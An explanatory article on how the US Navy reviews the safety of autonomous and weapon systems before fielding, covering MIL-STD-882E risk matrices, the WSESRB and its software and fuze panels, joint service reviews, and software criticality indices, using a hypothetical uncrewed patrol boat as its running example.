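# Safety Review of Autonomous Military Systems Before Fielding, with Naval Certification as the Main Case

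## What is a safety review before fielding?

A safety review before fielding is an examination of a new or changed military system by people outside the programme that builds it. They look for ways the system could cause unintended harm and judge whether the builders have done enough to address them. A system is fielded when units in the field or the fleet begin using it operationally. In the US Navy, the main reviewer of weapons is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board (WSESRB). The US Army and Air Force have their own boards.

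These reviews began with bombs, rockets, fuzes and the computers that fire them. They now also cover uncrewed boats and aircraft, and weapons that make some decisions without a person. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, programmes must assess hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence through the same process as any other hazard. That process is system safety, the engineering discipline of finding hazards, reducing their risk and recording who accepts the risk that remains.

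### Hazard, mishap and risk

The American vocabulary comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). When a contract requires the standard, its definitions and general requirements bind the contractor, even if the contract names none of the optional tasks.

Suppose the Navy sends out an uncrewed patrol boat at night, and its sensors sometimes miss small wooden fishing boats. That blind spot is a hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap, in this case a collision. A mishap is an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. Because the harm must be unintentional, the definition covers a missile that ignites on its own launcher but not one that destroys the ship it was aimed at.

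Severity measures how bad the mishap could be. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal one could cause a lost working day or cost at least $100,000, and negligible mishaps are less severe still. A collision with the patrol boat could drown a fisherman, so that hazard is catastrophic regardless of the boat's size.

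Probability measures how likely the mishap is. "Frequent" means likely to happen often in the life of one item, "occasional" means likely to happen at some point in that life, and "remote" means unlikely but possible. "Improbable" generally means a chance of less than one in a million. Engineers combine the two ratings in a matrix to get one of four risk levels.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
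|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the engineers think a collision is likely at some time in the patrol boat's life, the risk is high. They might add a second kind of sensor and a harbour speed limit that the control software enforces, then argue that a collision is now remote, which would lower the risk to serious. Still better evidence might lower it to medium, but no further, because the matrix has no "low" rating for a hazard that can kill. To get below medium, they would have to eliminate the hazard, and training, warnings and protective equipment don't count as elimination.

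Remedies also have an order of preference. Designers should first try to remove the hazard by choosing a different design, then alter the design to reduce the risk, then add engineered safety features, then warning devices, and use procedures and training last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, so telling the patrol boat's operators to watch the screen carefully in harbour would be a poor remedy.

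Filling in the probability column takes a good deal of judgement. Under the standard, measured failure rates are preferable, but where none exist engineers must use the verbal descriptions. A new kind of autonomous boat has almost no service history, so a rating of "remote" may be little more than informed opinion.

The risk left over after all this work is the residual risk. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) called it "residual mishap risk" and required programmes to report it to the appropriate authority for acceptance. The 2012 edition uses more specific terms: initial risk for the first assessment, target risk for the level the programme manager plans to reach, and event risk for a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular test or fielding. Under either edition, an official with the right authority must accept the risk before anyone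 exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. The standard defines "acceptable risk" as risk that this official is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition sets no numerical threshold, so acceptability is a named person's decision, and much of the safety review process exists to make sure that person understands the risk they are accepting.

The standard has changed since 2012. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that an amendment of 27 September 2023 added civilian harm to it. Programmes are to consider features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. This extends system safety somewhat beyond accidents, since the new definition covers civilian casualties from military operations during hostilities. DeLuca (2024) reported that a technical working group had found 62 gaps in the standard,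 and that the Air Force would prepare a successor in increments if the Department chose to revise it.

### The carrier fires

The Navy created its weapon safety board in response to two fires off Vietnam. On 26 October 1966, aboard the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany, a magnesium parachute flare ignited by accident, and a panicked sailor threw it back into the flare locker instead of overboard. The fire killed 44 people and injured 138. Many of the dead were pilots who were asleep when the smoke reached them.

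The second fire, aboard USS Forrestal on 29 July 1967, was worse. A fighter on the crowded flight deck switched from external to internal electrical power, and a fault fired one of its Zuni rockets across the deck into a parked attack aircraft. According to the Navy's official history, *USS Forrestal Disaster, 29 July 1967* (Cox, 2017), fuel poured out and caught fire, and at least one 1,000-pound bomb fell into the flames. The specialist fire team had trained with a newer type of bomb and expected to have about ten minutes before an explosion, but the bomb exploded after one minute and 34 seconds and killed almost the whole team. In all, 134 people died and 161 were injured.

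The ship's officers had known about the bombs, which were over a decade old and in very poor condition. The ordnance officer thought the crew should throw them overboard, but that would have meant cancelling the day's mission, so the captain reluctantly accepted the risk.

The Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* lists several underlying causes besides the unstable bombs: design flaws in the rocket launcher, waivers and improvised changes of procedure under combat pressure, poor communication about those changes, and too little firefighting training and equipment. Cox counts the creation of the WSESRB among the major changes that followed. The Navy established the board in 1968 to independently oversee each weapon programme's safety work, according to *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), a briefing by the Ordnance Safety & Security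 Activity (now known as NOSSA), which chairs the board. According to the briefing, a navy worries about weapon safety more than most because a ship carries its weapons and fuel along with its crew, who have nowhere to escape to.

Such a board needs to be independent because a programme manager has a budget and a delivery date to meet, and a captain has a mission to fly. *Independent Safety Review Boards* (Smith, 2015) describes the purpose of these boards as an unbiased assessment of a programme's safety processes by people outside it. Navy instructions set out how the WSESRB does this and how much power it has.

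Safety reviewers who examine a launcher's design can find the flaw that lets a power surge fire a rocket, but they have far less influence over a frightened sailor with a burning flare. Carrier fires also continued after the board was created. In January 1969, the exhaust of a badly placed aircraft starter set off another Zuni rocket aboard USS Enterprise, and 28 people died. Cox credits the quicker control of that fire to the lessons of the Forrestal and the absence of old bombs.

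### Other approvals a system needs

A system that satisfies the safety reviewers has other gates to pass, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Operational testers check whether the system does its job in realistic conditions, while safety reviewers examine what it could do to people and property if something goes wrong or if it works as designed at the wrong moment. The patrol boat could complete every practice mission and still have an unacceptable chance of running down a fishing boat. The two kinds of work overlap in time because a test can itself hurt someone. According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, developmental and operational tests are among the events that trigger a WSESRB review.

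Lawyers ask whether using the weapon as intended would comply with the law of war. Autonomous weapons also undergo a US policy review under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in which senior officials ask whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Passing one review does not excuse a weapon from the others. For example, a lawful torpedo may still be dangerous to store.

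Cybersecurity officials decide whether to accept the risk that somebody will attack the system's computers when they are running and connected to a network. Safety engineers also consider such attacks, because an enemy who takes over the patrol boat's controls can cause a collision.

Ship and aircraft certifiers check whether the vehicle itself is sound. They look at such things as a ship's hull, stability and machinery, or an aircraft's airworthiness. Some certification is very narrow. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, covers only whether a submarine will stay watertight and recover from flooding, while other reviewers assess its weapons and reactor.

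### What a machine decides, and who can stop it

The word "autonomous" causes confusion in all of these reviews because people use it both for how a machine reaches a decision and for how much authority it has to act on one. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) plots the two on separate axes, but it labels the far end of one "autonomy" and the far end of the other "autonomous". The guide is advice to programmes and does not have the force of the 2012 standard.

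On the first axis, the simplest functions are automatic. People have programmed every step, and the same input always gives the same output, as in an autopilot that holds a heading. An automated function reproduces more complicated human decisions, but it still mostly follows what programmers have written for a particular problem. The patrol boat, for example, might follow a long list of coded rules for giving way to other vessels. A learned function gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers could show a program many thousands of labelled pictures until it reliably picked out fishing boats, without anyone writing a rule for what a fishing boat looks like.

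A function is autonomous if the machine may carry it out without a person's approval, whether or not its software is learned. A gun with no learned software could be allowed to fire by itself at incoming missiles. A learned program might only put a label on an operator's screen, though that label can still matter for safety if the operator acts on it. The Department of Defense holds that no uncrewed system is fully autonomous and that each only performs some functions autonomously, so it makes more sense to ask about each function than about the whole boat.

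Three phrases describe the human part in a given function:

- With a human in the loop, the operator has the chance to approve important decisions before the machine carries them out.
- With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead by itself, and the operator can step in and stop it.
- With a human outside the loop, the machine can complete the task with no human intervention.

A human is "in the loop" if they approve the machine's action, either at the moment of decision or earlier, as when an operator approves a set of targets that the machine may then engage. A human "on the loop" is a safeguard only if they understand what is happening and have time to react. If the patrol boat turns towards a fishing boat three seconds before impact, a stop button on shore will probably not help.

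Learned functions also differ in when they learn. In the simpler arrangement, engineers train a model, test it, and freeze it, so the version at sea is the version they tested. The frozen model may still misidentify a fishing boat, but it does not change in service. An adaptive system keeps learning in service and can alter its own behaviour. If its decision logic changes after testing, reviewers can no longer rely on those tests to validate it. Supposedly identical boats could also behave differently if only one of them keeps learning on patrol.

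Even the frozen model is hard to review, because reviewers designed their methods for software whose behaviour they can trace to written instructions. If a requirement states that the patrol boat must stop when an object is within a certain distance, an engineer can read and test the code that makes it stop. If the boat fails to stop, someone can usually find the faulty line. A learned recogniser has ordinary code around it, but what it treats as a fishing boat depends on numbers set during training, and no line of code defines "small wooden boat at night". The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2021 that there may be no software specification to check such a function against, and that no finite amount of testing is sure to reveal everything it might do. The Department considered its existing software analysis sufficient for the time being, but expected it to fall short as autonomous software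 grew larger and more complex. It warned that reviewers might then be unable to certify the software, and therefore the system that depends on it.

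## Who reviews a naval weapon system, and what can they stop?

For US Navy weapons, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board (WSESRB) and its technical panels would certify such software. They can delay a weapon's first test aboard a ship or aircraft until they have reviewed it, but they can't cancel the weapon. The officials who run weapons purchasing, not the board, decide whether the Navy should accept the remaining risk, with more senior officials deciding on higher risks.

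### Where the board gets its authority

Two instructions give the board its authority, and both bind Navy programmes. OPNAVINST 8020.14 contains the explosives safety policy of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. The edition that the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity cited in 2005 required the commander of Naval Sea Systems Command to establish the board. NAVSEAINST 8020.6 is that command's instruction on how the board works. Edition C of SECNAVINST 5000.2, a higher instruction on Navy purchasing, also made the board the Navy's independent agent for reviewing weapon safety programmes, according to *Safety Process For Navy Gun and Ammunition Systems* by McConkie, Bushor and Filo. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5000.2G* is a later edition.

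The U.S. Navy (2022) issued its current explosives safety policy, OPNAVINST 8020.14B, on 18 July 2022. *Explosives Safety Policies, Procedures, and Requirements* (Naval Education and Training Command, 2024) lists it as the first reference. The current edition of NAVSEAINST 8020.6 is less certain. Kratovil (1998), in *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program for the Safe Manufacture, Storage*, cited edition D, and McConkie and colleagues cited edition E about ten years later. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)* cites only the "series", which covers whatever edition is in force. Most public accounts of the board's daily work are at least ten years old, so deadlines and workloads may have changed.

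### First contact and the safety data package

McConkie and colleagues include existing guns on new platforms among the systems that must go through the safety process before deployment. This would apply if the Navy put a gun on its uncrewed patrol boat, even if crewed ships had used that gun for years. The programme office has to request the board's review.

Kratovil, who ran the Navy's weapons and explosives safety office, thought the board should ideally review a weapon four times, typically early in research and development, before shipboard testing, and before the technical and operational evaluations. Programmes that skip or compress these stages should still come to the board as early as possible, and always before shipboard testing. The board can review the weapon again after a later product improvement or a mishap.

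The reviewers' main evidence is the safety data package, a detailed study of the weapon's hazards. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) provides a template for weapons that more than one service will use. Its mandatory contents include:

- the reason for the review, the limits of the assessment, and a summary of earlier reviews
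- the programme's schedule, and the members of its safety working group
- a description of the hardware, based on production-standard items, with its safety devices, explosives and batteries
- logic diagrams for safety-critical electronics or software outside the fuze
- an account of how the weapon works from storage to target, including every safety-critical function
- the hazard analyses, finished and planned, and the measures taken against each hazard
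- a comparison of the design with the relevant safety standards, showing where it falls short
- the number of hazards at each risk level, and the signed documents accepting any risk

Programmes add other, secondary material where the reviewers need it to understand the weapon. This includes the plan for operating it, each operator's duties, any commercial parts, open findings from the technical panels, and a brief description of the software with its version number. For the armed patrol boat, some of this would probably matter more than the description of the gun, because the new hazards come from the software that controls the gun and from the distance between the gun and its operator. Safety coordinators from each service help programmes tailor the package, so the coordinators can ask for more on these subjects.

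The programme office generates and supplies all the data. Reviewers can challenge an analysis, but they work largely from what the programme gives them. If nobody on the programme has noticed a hazard, the board may catch it only if a member has seen something similar on another weapon.

### Why software gets its own panel

Before the board meets, technical review panels of specialists may examine the software and the fuze separately. The board began setting up these panels in the late 1980s. Soto, a fuze engineer at the Navy's China Lake weapons laboratory and a member of the fuze panel, said in 2011 that a panel lets experts examine one subject more deeply and shortens the board's own review. A programme has two hours before the full board, including questions. A typical fuze panel review takes four to six hours of presentation and discussion, and the members then confer for at least two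 more.

The Software System Safety Technical Review Panel (SSSTRP) examines how a programme has analysed and tested its safety-critical software. It also reviews firmware (software built into a device) and software-like devices. McConkie and colleagues call control software the main emphasis of gun system safety. On the patrol boat, software might control where the gun can point and when it can fire, and a general weapons board could hardly check that code in two hours. How much analysis and testing the panel expects depends on the software's level of rigor.

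The Fuze and Initiation Systems Technical Review Panel (FISTRP) reviews the devices that arm and detonate a munition. One of its criteria is that if a munition explodes at the shortest distance at which it can arm, the chance that it hits the launching platform, or that a hazardous fragment hits a person, should be below one in 10,000. If the chance is higher, the programme must ask an official to accept the risk.

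The board's chair appoints the chair of each panel, who appoints its members, subject to the board's approval. Members are typically government employees from Navy laboratories, and Army and Air Force reviewers may take part. In 2011 the fuze panel had 14 members. Six came from China Lake, three each from the laboratories at Indian Head and Dahlgren, and one each from NOSSA and the Navy's bomb disposal centre. For software, the board has also drawn on specialists from Dahlgren's software safety office.

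According to Kratovil, the board's charter bars members from reviewing a system if they have any responsibility for its design, production or use. But many reviewers come from the laboratories that help the Navy develop its weapons. It would be hard to find people who understand naval fuzes and have never worked with their designers.

The fuze panel needs its data package 21 days before a formal review. It gives the programme draft findings at the end of the session, but these are not final until the board accepts them.

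Companies have often failed the software panel's reviews. In *Requirements Framework for the Software Systems Safety Review Panel (SSSTRP)*, Luqi, Berzins and Rivera (2009) blamed the high failure rate mainly on the lack of structure in the companies' review packages, which led to inconsistent documents and inconsistent standards for judging them. They also found that the Navy had no single safety standard for commercial software in its weapons and evaluated it case by case. They proposed a framework of measurable requirements that both the companies and the panel could use. If they were right, some of the failures came from poor paperwork and not from dangerous software, and a panel given poor paperwork has no good way to tell which.

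### The board meeting and its findings

NOSSA provides the board's chair and secretariat. The other members come from the Navy's sea and air systems commands, Marine Corps Systems Command, the fleet, the Chief of Naval Operations' staff, the Naval Safety Center, and the Navy's bomb disposal and health organisations. In the late 1990s, the board normally met in the last week of the month and formally reviewed about 55 systems a year. A court reporter transcribed the meetings.

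After the review, the board concurs or does not concur with the design and makes recommendations. The programme manager must respond with the actions the programme has taken or plans to take. To close a fuze panel finding, the programme sends a written justification through its contact at NOSSA or presents one at a formal review, since findings can't be closed at informal meetings.

When a design doesn't meet a requirement, the programme must work out what hazard this creates, quantify the risk and consider ways to reduce it before asking an official to accept the risk that remains.

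### What the board can stop

Edition D of NAVSEAINST 8020.6 required an appropriate WSESRB review before any weapon programme could begin shipboard or aircraft testing or receive production approval. Under that rule, the Navy could not send the patrol boat to sea for test firing before the review.

The rule requires a review, but not necessarily the board's agreement. Kratovil wrote that the board had neither the authority nor the intent to "impede the normal progress" of a weapon purchase. But he also wrote that the Navy authorises production only after the programme has successfully completed its reviews, which suggests the board has more power than that. The most likely explanation is that when the board objects, the programme can either fix the problem or ask a more senior official to accept the risk.

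The board also makes recommendations to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may enter its next phase. If a programme manager disregards the board's objection, this superior may have read it too and could stop the programme.

The Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board has more formal approval power. According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, the board approves munitions for live flight testing and certifies that they are safe for operational use.

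### Who accepts the risk

Once the programme has done what it can about a hazard, the risk level determines who must accept the rest.

| Risk level | Official who accepts it for the Navy | Must the users' representative agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Assistant Secretary of the Navy for Research, Development and Acquisition | Yes |
| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Yes |
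| Medium | Programme manager | No |
| Low | Programme manager | No |

The rules for accepting serious risks have become stricter. In 1998, a program manager could accept such a risk, but by 2005 acceptance required a program executive officer.

Under the table, the probability rating for the patrol boat's collision hazard determines who makes the decision. A rating of "occasional" sends it to the Assistant Secretary, "remote" to the program executive officer, and "improbable" to the programme manager. A change in the engineers' opinion could therefore hand the decision to the person responsible for delivering the boat on time. Questioning that opinion is one of the most useful things the board can do, and it can do so formally because its concurrence covers the assessed risk of any hazard that the programme can't eliminate.

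The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate the weapon, but no one represents the fishermen at this stage, so their safety depends on the engineers, the reviewers and the official who signs.

### When more than one service will use the weapon

A weapon that is safe enough for one service can cause problems aboard another service's ships. When Army helicopters embarked on the aircraft carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower in September 1994, they carried more thermite grenades than the ship's jettison lockers could hold, and the Navy did not permit them. In 2001, Army special operations forces brought munitions aboard USS Kitty Hawk that were either unsafe near radio transmitters or untested for that hazard. The ship had to restrict its transmissions while crews handled these munitions, which reduced its ability to communicate and to detect and track other craft.

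The services now review shared weapons together under Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.69, *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014, last amended in 2018). The manual applies even if a second service only stores or transports the weapon. The WSESRB meets with the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and two Air Force boards, one for nonnuclear munitions and one for directed energy weapons such as lasers. The joint review happens alongside each service's normal review and does not add another layer.

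A coordinator from the service leading the purchase decides whether a weapon needs a joint review. The boards can meet in person, hold a video or telephone conference, or work by correspondence. For a meeting, the programme must deliver its safety data package at least 45 days ahead and its slides two weeks ahead, and it normally has two hours to present. The boards then issue one set of findings, which all the chairs sign and which includes any board's separate position.

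The services' software panels can also meet jointly as the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities (JS-SSA). They work under the direction of the boards and report their findings to them. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* lists the JS-SSA as the reviewer of joint software safety programmes, and it calls further development of the discipline "imperative" because of autonomy, artificial intelligence and increasingly complex software.

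Joint boards must review a weapon before operational forces receive and use it. Weapons for urgent wartime needs get priority, but they still need a review.

### When the programme disagrees

A programme manager who disagrees with a joint finding can first try to settle it with the boards' members through the lead coordinator. If that fails, the manager can ask for a meeting of the boards' chairs.

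If the chairs can't resolve the matter either, each sets out the risk of leaving the finding open and any limits on operations that would result. The programme manager then takes the dispute to the official in each affected service who can accept that level of risk. If the official accepts the risk, the programme manager must record any restrictions on using, handling, transporting or storing the weapon, and the boards receive copies. For example, the Navy might accept a type of ammunition for the patrol boat but forbid crews to store it aboard an aircraft carrier.

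A programme can field a weapon over a safety board's objection, but only after the chairs have explained the risk to a named official and that official has signed to accept it.

### Autonomous systems outside the board's remit

Before the Navy armed the patrol boat, the WSESRB would probably not have reviewed it. The joint review manual defines a weapon as munitions, directed energy weapons or rail guns, together with the systems that fire, launch and control them, including their safety-critical software. It excludes parts of a vehicle unrelated to its weapons, such as the engine. This definition applies only to joint reviews, but the Navy's own policy is also about ammunition and explosives. An unarmed boat with no explosives aboard falls outside both, even if its steering software could kill someone.

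The boundary is less clear in other cases. An unarmed boat that sends targets directly to another ship's gun might count as part of the system that controls the gun. The armed patrol boat's firing software clearly falls within the definition and its engine clearly doesn't, but its navigation software might if it also manoeuvres the boat into a firing position. The Navy's separate boards for lithium batteries and lasers might review parts of an unarmed boat.

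An unarmed boat's programme must still identify hazards and have the right official accept the risk. The boat also goes through the Navy's general engineering reviews. *Safety in Systems Engineering Technical Review (SETR) Tutorial* (McKinlay, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) describes these reviews as including safety questions for every Navy and Marine Corps purchasing programme. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether engineers have looked for hazards in similar older systems and whether anyone has checked the operating plan for safety limits. The review leader comes from outside the programme office but usually works in the same systems command. Safety is one subject among several, including cost, performance and readiness for production. Other certifiers look at the hull and navigation.

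An unarmed boat can therefore enter service without a weapon safety board having examined the software that steers it. If the Navy adds a gun several years later, the WSESRB will have to review the boat and gun together after the builders have made most of their decisions about that software, when changes are likely to cost more.

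## How closely do reviewers examine the software, and what do they look for?

Reviewers on the Navy's software panel mostly examine records of the developer's own analysis and testing, not the code. The amount of analysis and testing they expect depends on how bad a mishap the software could cause and whether anything else could prevent it. MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 system safety standard, sets a binding method for determining that amount. A later guide from the services' software reviewers breaks the work into tasks that programmes may adapt.

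### Why software has no failure probability

Engineers can estimate how reliable a mechanical part is by counting past failures. If a navy has run 500 identical fuel pumps for ten years, it knows roughly how often one breaks and can use that figure for a new boat with the same pump. By contrast, the Department of Defense holds that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data, because most software is specific to one application.

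Software also fails differently from a pump. Pumps wear out at different times. A programming fault is in every copy of the program from the day someone writes it, but does no harm until particular inputs trigger it. The patrol boat's software might steer correctly for a thousand nights, then turn the wrong way the first time two fishing boats cross in front of it. Those thousand nights are weak evidence of how it will handle that situation.

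Engineers rate software on the severity of the possible mishap and on how much control the software has over the hardware that could cause it. They still estimate a probability for the mishap as a whole, because the risk matrix requires one, but they don't give the software its own failure rate.

This makes it hard to calculate the chance of a collision with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a mishap. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) recommends assuming that the software fails, which means setting its failure probability to one. Suppose the patrol boat hits a fishing boat only if its obstacle detector and an independent radar both miss it, and the radar misses one boat in 1,000. The calculated chance of a collision is then 1 × 1/1,000, or one in 1,000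 encounters, however good the detector is. Without the radar, the calculated chance is one. The calculation shows how much the design depends on one piece of software, but it doesn't predict how often the boat will actually collide.

Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, traced the method to a 2010 joint handbook and a 2008 NATO guide on software in munitions. The 2012 edition of the standard made the method part of the mandatory safety process.

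### Control categories and the criticality index

Engineers start by putting each software function into one of five software control categories.

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in to prevent the mishap |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a fault and step in; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately |
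| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazardous condition |
| 4 | Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and neither provides nor carries safety-significant information |

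"Autonomous" has a narrow meaning here. A simple autopilot with no learned functions belongs in category 1 if nothing could correct its errors in time. A program that only displays a warning can be in category 2 if someone could die because the warning came late or not at all.

The severity categories are the same four that engineers use for risk, from catastrophic, which includes any death, through critical and marginal to negligible. The control category and the severity together give the software criticality index:

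| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This matrix looks like the risk matrix but doesn't use probability. An index of 1 means that the developer must do more work to check the design, not that the design is unacceptable. The standard sets a minimum amount of this work, called the level of rigor, for each index. It also sets the risk level that the programme must record if the work isn't done.

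| Index | Minimum work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth for safety | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth for safety | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth for safety | Medium |
| 4 | Test for safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function doesn't affect safety | None |

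When tasks such as code analysis are missing, the programme manager can either pay for them or prepare a formal risk assessment for someone to accept. For index 1 software in the Navy, the risk is high, so the Assistant Secretary would have to accept it.

Finishing all the tasks doesn't automatically make the risk low. Engineers reassess the hazard using what they learned from the work.

Organisations can alter these tables with formal approval. In May 2026 an Air Force test organisation, AEDC (2026), issued a version that labels the control categories A to E and treats every serious risk as high. The Department of Defense advises that an altered matrix should require at least as much work as the original.

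### An obstacle detector, with and without an independent check

Suppose the patrol boat's obstacle detector sends commands straight to the rudder. The boat has no second sensor, and an operator on shore would see a wrong turn too late to correct it. If the detector misses a fishing boat, nothing else will prevent the collision, so the detector is in category 1. A collision could drown someone, so the severity is catastrophic and the index is 1. The developer must therefore analyse everything from the requirements down to the code.

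The builders then add an independent radar and a separate cut-off that stops the engines when the radar finds something the detector has missed. If this leaves enough time to stop the boat, the detector moves to category 2. But its index is still 1, because the matrix gives categories 1 and 2 the same index when someone could die. The developer therefore has as much work to do on the detector as before, and probably more work in total, because anything engineers add to control a catastrophic hazard can itself be a safety-critical item. Any software in the cut-off needs its own category and index.

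To lower the detector to index 2, the builders would have to change how it steers the boat. The detector could propose a turn, and a separate controller could check the radar before completing the command. The boat would also need redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition the engineers have defined, such as the detector missing another boat or the camera picture freezing. The detector would then meet the definition of category 3.

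| Arrangement | Category | Index if someone could die | Index if the worst outcome is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector steers with no independent check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An independent radar and a cut-off can stop the boat in time | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A separate controller must complete each command, with redundant protection | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the joint guide's table, the phases from requirements to testing contain 53 required tasks at index 1, 48 at index 2, 37 at index 3 and 26 at index 4, in addition to baseline tasks that apply to every programme. Category 3 would put the patrol boat's software at index 2 instead of index 1, which would spare its developer only five tasks. But those five are among the most laborious, and include detailed code walkthroughs, a check that every variable and functional statement in safety-critical code behaves as intended, and the most demanding kind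 of coverage testing.

The radar may be well worth having even if the index stays at 1, because it could lower the collision's rating in the risk matrix.

Reviewers should closely question a claim of category 3. If the detector and the radar share a power supply, a single failure could disable both, so the check isn't independent. The categories are also somewhat ambiguous. The Department of Defense associates category 1 with complex software on interacting parallel processors, and category 2 with moderately complex software that has no parallel processing or few interfaces. A detector that runs on several processors at once might fit parts of both descriptions.

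### Who does the work, and who checks it

The joint guide lists each task, who is responsible for it, and what document or result it should produce. The guide is advisory, so a developer only has to carry out the tasks that the Navy includes in the contract or that are in the approved safety plan. The Navy initiated a review of the guide by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the comments led the authorities to revise the section on analysing code for the current version.

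The guide assigns nearly all of the technical work to the developer's own safety engineers, programmers and testers. It also lists independent reviews, in which someone other than the developer checks the requirements, design and code, but these happen only when the customer or contract calls for them. Without them, reviewers on the safety panel may be the first outsiders to question the analysis. According to the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, the developer must eventually be able to answer "How did you meet LOR [level of rigor] requirements?" and "Where is the evidence?"

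Before design begins, the developer and the Navy agree on a table of tasks for each index. They can drop tasks if they justify doing so, though the guide strongly recommends getting the reviewers' agreement as well. A programme with very many requirements and little time might review only those where a failure could have catastrophic or critical results. According to the guide, money and deadlines influence these choices, but cuts made for those reasons will probably increase the safety risk, or at least make the reviewers harder to satisfy.

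### Functional hazard analysis

The functional hazard analysis identifies which parts of the software matter for safety. Engineers list everything the system does and ask what would happen if each function didn't run, worked badly, ran in the wrong order, or ran at the wrong time. For example, the patrol boat should stop when an obstacle comes within a set distance. If that function fails, the boat might carry on at full speed, slow down without stopping, put the engine into reverse before reducing speed, or stop several seconds too late.

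Each failure can have a different consequence, and engineers rate the function by the worst consequence. They then identify the software that performs the function and assign that software a control category and an index.

Reviewers also look for functions that nobody asked for. Commercial components often have undocumented features. For example, a camera bought for the patrol boat might restart itself to install an update. The engineers have to show that the system can't perform an unwanted function or that something blocks the function whenever it would be dangerous.

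The reviewer receives a table that lists each function with the ways it can fail, the consequences, the severity and the index. The table also maps each safety function to the parts of the code that perform it, so a reviewer concerned about collisions can see which modules to ask about.

### Safety requirements and traceability

Engineers next go through the specifications and tag every requirement that affects safety. Some add danger because of what they ask the system to do. The guide's example is "Issue Fire Command", which the patrol boat's gun would need. Others are general good practice, such as starting up in a known safe state. The rest deal with particular causes of a hazard. If a frozen camera picture could cause a collision, engineers might require the boat to slow down when the picture hasn't changed for half a second.

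Each requirement takes the index of the function it belongs to. The engineers also decide whether it will be verified by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test.

The main result is a traceability matrix, which links each hazard to the requirements that control it, and then to the design, code, tests and test results. A reviewer can follow the links from the collision hazard to a test report, or work back from a test. Reviewers can also see gaps where a hazard has no requirement or a requirement has no test.

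The authorities consider missing, unclear or incorrect requirements to be the main cause of software defects. If they are right, reviewers may learn more from these links than from the code. For example, a programmer could correctly implement the requirement "stop at 20 metres" on a boat that needs 60 metres to stop.

### Architecture and partitioning

As the design becomes more detailed, engineers examine how hardware failures, software failures and human errors could combine. They record the results in the subsystem and system hazard analyses, sometimes with fault trees for the worst mishaps. These analyses also help them decide which part of the software should detect a fault and how the system should recover.

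At indexes 1 and 2, the developer must separate software held to a high level of rigor from software held to a lower one. On the patrol boat, this might mean that a fault in the program that records video can't take memory or processing time from the program that stops the boat. The developer must also analyze the connections between safety-critical parts and assess how the design handles heavy demands on memory and processing. Reviewers receive the results of the analysis and design documents that show the separation.

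Separation also affects how much retesting later changes require. When the developer updates a safety function at index 3 or above, it must completely retest that function and, just as rigorously, any ordinary software that it hasn't separated from it. For example, if the video recorder and the stopping program share memory without protection, the developer must retest the recorder to the same standard whenever it changes the stopping program.

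### Design and code analysis

At index 1, engineers trace every path through a safety function to check that it leads to the intended result. They look for "dead" code that the program can never reach, and for unintended ways into or out of the function.

They then go through the code itself. Besides checking that the programmer understood the requirements, they ask questions such as:

- Does the code handle abnormal inputs as well as expected ones?
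- Do its actions happen in the right order and at the right time?
- Could two parts of the program change the same data at once and corrupt it?
- Could two processes each wait for the other to finish, so that the controls freeze?
- Is there code that serves no purpose, or that does something nobody intended?

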